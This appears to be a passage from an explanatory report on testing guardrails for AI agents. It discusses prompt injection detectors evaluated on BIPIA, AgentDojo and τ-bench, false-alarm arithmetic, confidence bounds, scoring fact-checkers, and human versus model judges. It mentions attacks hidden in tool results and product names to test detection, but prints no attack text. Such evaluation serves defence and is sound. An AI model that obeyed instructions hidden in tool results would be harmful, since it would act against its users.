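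A sound evaluation needs test cases from sources the developer did not train on, not just cases held back from training. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless text. PIGuard then caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's public training data contain 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks Liu tested was among them, but the training and test attacks came from the same generator and were hidden in the same kinds of text. Mozilla.ai's high scores for PIGuard also came from BIPIA's emails and tables, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on an agent's tool results.

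Training on an attack's wording did not by itself improve detection. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the cases with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the cases with other attacks.

The test also needs attackers who know the guardrail and adapt to it, since fixed attacks give only an upper bound on detection.

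### Alarms, interrupted runs and sample size

As with Claude Code's guard model, most alarms may be false because harmful calls are rare. Suppose the charity's agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. The guardrail catches 90% of the harmful calls and flags 1% of the others:

```
harmful and flagged        100 × 90%      =     90
harmless and flagged    99,900 × 1%       =    999
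all alarms                                =  1,089
share that are real         90 / 1,089    ≈     8%
```

A reviewer would read about 12 alarms to find each harmful call. Catching all 100 harmful calls would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

The share of a guardrail's alerts that are real depends heavily on how common harm is. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that about 60% of its best judge's alerts would be real "at realistic base rates", but the calculation uses the share of harmful cases in its test set, 8.1%. The judge caught 95.4% of harmful cases and had a false alarm rate of 5.6%. At those rates, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real if one case in 1,000 were harmful.

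False alarms also add up within a run. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless run of 50 calls meets at least one is:

```
1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%
```

Real errors are often not independent. In Liu's replay of AgentDojo, tasks had about 3.5 tool results on average. ProtectAI v2, an open detector, flagged 30.1% of the harmless results and stopped 69.1% of tasks, close to the roughly 71% expected if its false alarms were independent. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more of the harmless results, 31.9%, but stopped only 53.6% of tasks, compared with an expected 74% or so. Its false alarms were probably concentrated in certain tasks. The charity should therefore count interrupted runs directly.

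A third calculation concerns claims of perfection. Suppose the guardrail catches all 300 harmful cases in the test. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 1% would manage this about 5% of the time:

```
0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%
```

So at 95% confidence, the result shows only that the miss rate is below about 1%. After *n* cases without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*. Showing a rate below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss. If the charity had 400 harmful cases and held back 100 for testing, catching all 100 would show only that the rate is below about 3%.

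The same limit applies to false alarms. The best detector in Liu's comparison, from Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.9%, which could interrupt more than a third of 50-call runs. The same detector flagged 0.7% of Liu's 1,533 harmless τ-bench results.

All of this assumes that the test cases are representative of what the agent will encounter. For example, results from three hundred rewordings of one attack would support a claim about that attack only.

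### Scoring a guardrail that searches

A guardrail that searches can be right for bad reasons, or too slow to use, so the charity needs several measures:

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Miss rate on false claims and false alarm rate on true ones |
| Evidence | Share of verdicts with a passage that supports them, applies to this user and was in force on the date |
| Search | Share of claims needing outside evidence on which the guardrail searched, and share of other claims on which it searched anyway |
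| Abstention | Share of undecidable claims it left undecided, and share of decidable ones |
| Delay | Median time per answer, and the time that the slowest 5% of answers exceed |
| Cost | Price per answer |

The search measure requires a label for whether each claim needs outside evidence. Mozilla.ai reported the average number of tool calls per run for its judges, but that average doesn't show whether a judge searched on the claims that needed it.

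Abstention needs a decision about values. Suppose guardrail A judges all 100 claims in a test and gets 80 right. Guardrail B judges 70 of the same claims, gets 66 right, and leaves 30 undecided. If a correct verdict earns one point, "undecided" earns nothing and a wrong verdict loses *k* points, the scores are:

```
A = 80 − 20k
B = 66 −  4k
B scores higher when k > 14/16 ≈ 0.9
```

The charity would probably choose a *k* well above 1 for appeal deadlines, because a wrong deadline does more harm than an admission that the agent isn't sure. For opening hours, it might prefer A. Claims that the evidence can't settle need separate scoring, because "undecided" is the correct verdict for them.

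Cost can also rule out the most accurate checker. Huang and colleagues' fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. Running on GPT-4.1, it was 83.4% accurate and cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. At these rates, checking the eight claims in the Milan answer would cost about $9.30 individually or $1.70 as a group. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the expense limits real-time use.

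Their results also show how much a single score can hide. The published figures for accuracy, precision and recall imply these error rates, in percent:

| Checker | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9 | 59 | about 20 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | 1 | about 78 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4 | 12 | about 24 |

GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the team adapted to check claims, scored 13 points higher than SAFE. But it passed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, so as a guardrail it would add delay but little protection. SAFE, by contrast, would flag most correct answers. A checker that accepted every claim would have scored about 60%, which is higher than SAFE's score.

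### Retrieval failures and judgement failures

Huang and colleagues attribute SAFE's false alarms to its reliance on search snippets. This is plausible, but DeepFact-Eval searches and judges differently from SAFE, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered.

To separate the causes, the charity can have its guardrail judge each claim twice, once with its own search and once with a saved passage that settles the question. Results for 100 claims might look like this (the numbers are invented):

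| | Right with the saved passage | Wrong with the saved passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right with its own search | 66 | 4 |
| Wrong with its own search | 24 | 6 |

In the six cases at the bottom right, the guardrail had the evidence and misjudged it, so a better search engine would not help. The 24 cases beside them look like retrieval failures, and the search logs can show whether the guardrail didn't search, found only a page from 2025, or found the decree without opening the right article. But if the right passage was already in its input the first time, retrieval had worked, and the other pages probably caused the error. The paired experiments on guard models showed that extra text can easily do this.

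A person needs to read the four cases at the top right, because the guardrail may have found a clearer page than the one the charity saved, or it may have guessed.

### Records that make scores comparable

Two scores for the same guardrail can differ because of the data, the threshold or the software that ran the test. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a library that gives different guardrails a common interface, therefore records the test conditions with each score. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, these are the dataset and its version, how the tester translated labels, the measure, the rule for setting the threshold, and the software used. The library ranks two scores together only if all of these match. Each record also gives the score's origin and can flag possible training on the test data. A missing score appears as a dash, not a zero.

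The example in the documentation shows why the flag is useful. A prompt injection detector from the company deepset has an F1 score of 0.91 on a dataset that deepset also used for training. Liu left the same detector out of the comparison because it classified every harmless passage from a collection of software documentation as a prompt injection.

A record for an agent guardrail would need several details that example lacks, including the number of cases and runs, a margin of error, the version and date of the labels, task success with and without the guardrail, and delay. It would also need the exact input format, because the format can change the results. Sheltron, one detector in Liu's test, accepts a tag for the source of a text. Changing the tag from "other" to "tool result" cut its false alarm rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

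Public bodies have published more general guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers language models and agent systems, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers want the final version to include repeated runs and the variation in results for each task. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record the model version, provider and settings, and to keep complete logs, including those of any model used as a judge. However, its guidance excludes tests of agents and adversarial tests of safeguards, the two things a charity testing an agent guardrail needs most.

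The joint US practices of October 2026 recommend that independent evaluators assess a developer's monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.) The practices mainly cover incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. All this guidance would help a tester plan and document a study, but it doesn't provide a common format for guardrail results.

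### Fixed benchmarks or tests for each use

A small charity can't easily write 3,000 harmful test cases, but a fixed public benchmark costs it almost nothing. A fixed benchmark also lets it compare products from vendors that would each prefer a different test. NIST describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money.

The argument for custom tests is that a guardrail's performance in one setting may not carry over to another. Liu compared how different benchmarks rank detectors, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench. With 15 detectors, neither figure is clearly different from zero. For false alarm rates on harmless tool results,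 τ between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67. A public agent benchmark may therefore be good enough to rule out guardrails that raise too many false alarms, but not to choose the one that catches the most attacks.

Language and setting are also reasons to build a custom test. Before writing its humanitarian policies, Mozilla.ai ran 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish-Sorani and Pashto. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes how native speakers scored the answers on six criteria and how recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals, became rules in the policies. A general benchmark would probably have missed the danger of sending an asylum seeker to their own embassy.

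Custom tests leave more choices to the tester, who may have a product to sell. Even a neutral tester's choices can affect the results. τ-bench doesn't provide a place to insert attacks, so Liu put them in product names. Liu acknowledges that putting them elsewhere might have favoured other detectors.

The two approaches can share a procedure. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. Liu's replay could also serve as a fixed procedure for local data, because any developer with a list of correct tool calls can run it on their own agent's tools. An organisation could then compare the error rates of two guardrails on its own data, though error rates from organisations with different data would still not be comparable.

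### Model judges and human experts

Experts make mistakes, so human labels, the usual standard for a test, can be wrong. Huang and colleagues had specialists with PhD-level knowledge check claims from research reports in their own fields. The team hid among these 143 claims whose status it already knew. Working alone, the specialists labeled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then reviewed verdicts and reasons from three progressively stronger fact-checking agents, and after the third round their accuracy was 90.9%.

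The results of the first review show how the two worked together:

```
specialist right alone                61%
agent right alone                     73%
specialist right after the review     80%

specialist corrected by the agent     22%
specialist misled by the agent         3%
```

This supports using models to help experts, with some reservations. The team had planted errors in 120 of the 143 known claims, so a person who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%. The test mostly measured whether people notice planted errors. Some of the gain may also come from looking at the same claims again.

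A model judging alone has different weaknesses. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people checked 300 claims that automatic methods had already labelled. Where the two people agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from VeriScore, a fact-checker that searches the web, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. If the charity relied on such labels, it would penalise its guardrail for passing claims that were supported. A model judge may also miss the same errors as the guardrail, especially if both use the same model, as in GuardianAgentBench.

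Using models to check claims is cheaper than using human experts. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert hours for 944 claims. At that rate, 3,000 claims would take almost 1,300 hours, and few legal aid charities could spare an asylum lawyer for that long. But only such a lawyer can settle which deadline applies in a disputed case, and only a Farsi speaker can tell whether a translation has left out a condition.

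NAAIMES recommends validating a model judge against people on a representative sample, and mentions *prediction-powered inference*, a way to use that sample to correct the judge's results. In its simplest form, the tester adds the average difference between the person and the model to the model's overall figure. Suppose a model judge marks 12% of 2,000 answers as false. A lawyer then checks a random 200 of them and marks 9% as false, while the judge had marked 13% of the same 200:

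```
corrected share of false answers = 12% + (9% − 13%) = 8%
```

The corrected figure still has a margin of error, which depends mostly on the 200 answers the lawyer read. Those answers also have to be a random sample. If the lawyer checked only the answers the judge had marked as false, nobody would find the wrong deadlines the judge had accepted.
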